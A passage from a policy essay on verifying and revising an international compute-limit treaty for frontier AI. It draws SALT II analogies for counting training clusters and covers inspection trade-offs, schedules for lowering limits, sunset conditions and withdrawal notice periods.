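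To classify a project, inspectors must understand it, and the projects they most need to understand are the ones a rival would most like to copy. Daley argues that every gain in assurance may expose valuable information, and that attempts to protect the information leave more doubt about compliance. This affects R most, because a foreign inspector checking it may have to see the research that gives a country its lead in algorithms, whereas checking T involves seeing chips and power lines.

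### Could clusters count by type?

SALT II avoided a similar problem by counting MIRVed missiles by type. A compute treaty could likewise count every cluster capable of a large run as if it were carrying one out. At 40 percent use, about 8,000 linked H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year, so each group of 8,000 would count as one run toward the limit of N.

The rule would fail in that simple form. The larger country has enough chips for 126 such groups, and under N = 3 it would have to break up 123 of them, even though most of its chips serve customers. SALT II's rule also overcounted, but nearly all the missiles it covered carried MIRVs. A rule that overcounts by a factor of 40 would in effect severely limit T.

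It would work better if training clusters looked different from the rest, as SALT II required of new silos for MIRVed missiles. The visible difference could be the network, because large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, while a model that serves customers can run on a much smaller group. The larger country could declare research sites with 150,000 chips, the 15 percent that R allows, and put the other 850,000 in sites with slow links between groups of chips. Inspectors at the sites with slow links would check cables and switches instead of reading code. Koopmanschap and Barten found restrictions on these links in five of the eight plans they reviewed.

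This would make m and N easier to verify, since a large run could happen only at a research site. It would help less with verifying R, because customer sites could produce the huge numbers of answers that reinforcement learning needs and send the text to a research site over an ordinary connection. Customer sites could also run AI agents that do research. Inspectors would still have to check what some of those 850,000 chips were doing.

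The difference is also easier to reverse. Rebuilding a silo takes months and is visible to satellites, whereas a company might install faster network equipment indoors in much less time. And if developers learn to train large models over slow links, the difference between the two kinds of site will no longer matter. The type rule is therefore useful alongside inspections, but it could not replace them as it did in 1979.

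### Revising the limits

Better algorithms would weaken all four limits, and m most directly. If the operations needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, m would have to fall just as fast. With R unchanged, the number of full-sized runs that fit within it would then rise from 19 to 57 after one year and 170 after two. N would prevent that, as long as the lower boundary for a large run fell along with m.

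Somebody has to decide on these changes. The critique of Plan A faults the plan for detailing how to make compute visible to governments without including decision procedures. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can block a change. The treaty could instead include a schedule, as SALT II did for its overall ceiling, under which the limit m would fall each year unless both countries agreed to stop it. A country with a growing lead in algorithms could then no longer use a veto to protect that lead.

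The parties would also need a way to relax the limits once AI became safer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines raising a single limit on training compute in steps, each after the parties have met a condition. With nested limits, the parties could choose which one to raise first. It would be safer to raise N first and m last, because a higher N would allow more models of a size that researchers had already studied, while a higher m would allow models that might be more capable than any before.

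Finke reviewed eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, including START, the 1972 treaty on missile defence and the Washington Naval Treaty. None said what would have to happen for the parties to consider its purpose achieved and end it. Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for ending the treaty, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

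Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed-term treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. Under the nested scheme, they could buy chips up to T, use all of R to improve their algorithms and save their best ideas for the first run after the treaty expired. Unused runs under N should expire at the end of each year, or a country could save them and carry out nine large runs in the third year.

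### Leaving the treaty

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. START required six months' notice and New START required three. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, because the fastest-built leading data centre took that long to construct. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months.

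Four months may be too short for a party with few chips. Its rival could leave the treaty and move chips from customers to training without building anything. With all its chips on training, the larger country in the example could complete 10²⁶ operations about every three days, while the smaller one would need about 29 days. The smaller country would therefore want a long notice period to give it time to build data centres, and the larger one would prefer a short period.

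Giving notice of withdrawal would not change how many chips the larger country had on the day it left. R, N and m would stop having any effect then, but the effect of a low T would last longer, because a country that had kept its total down would still have to make or buy more chips.
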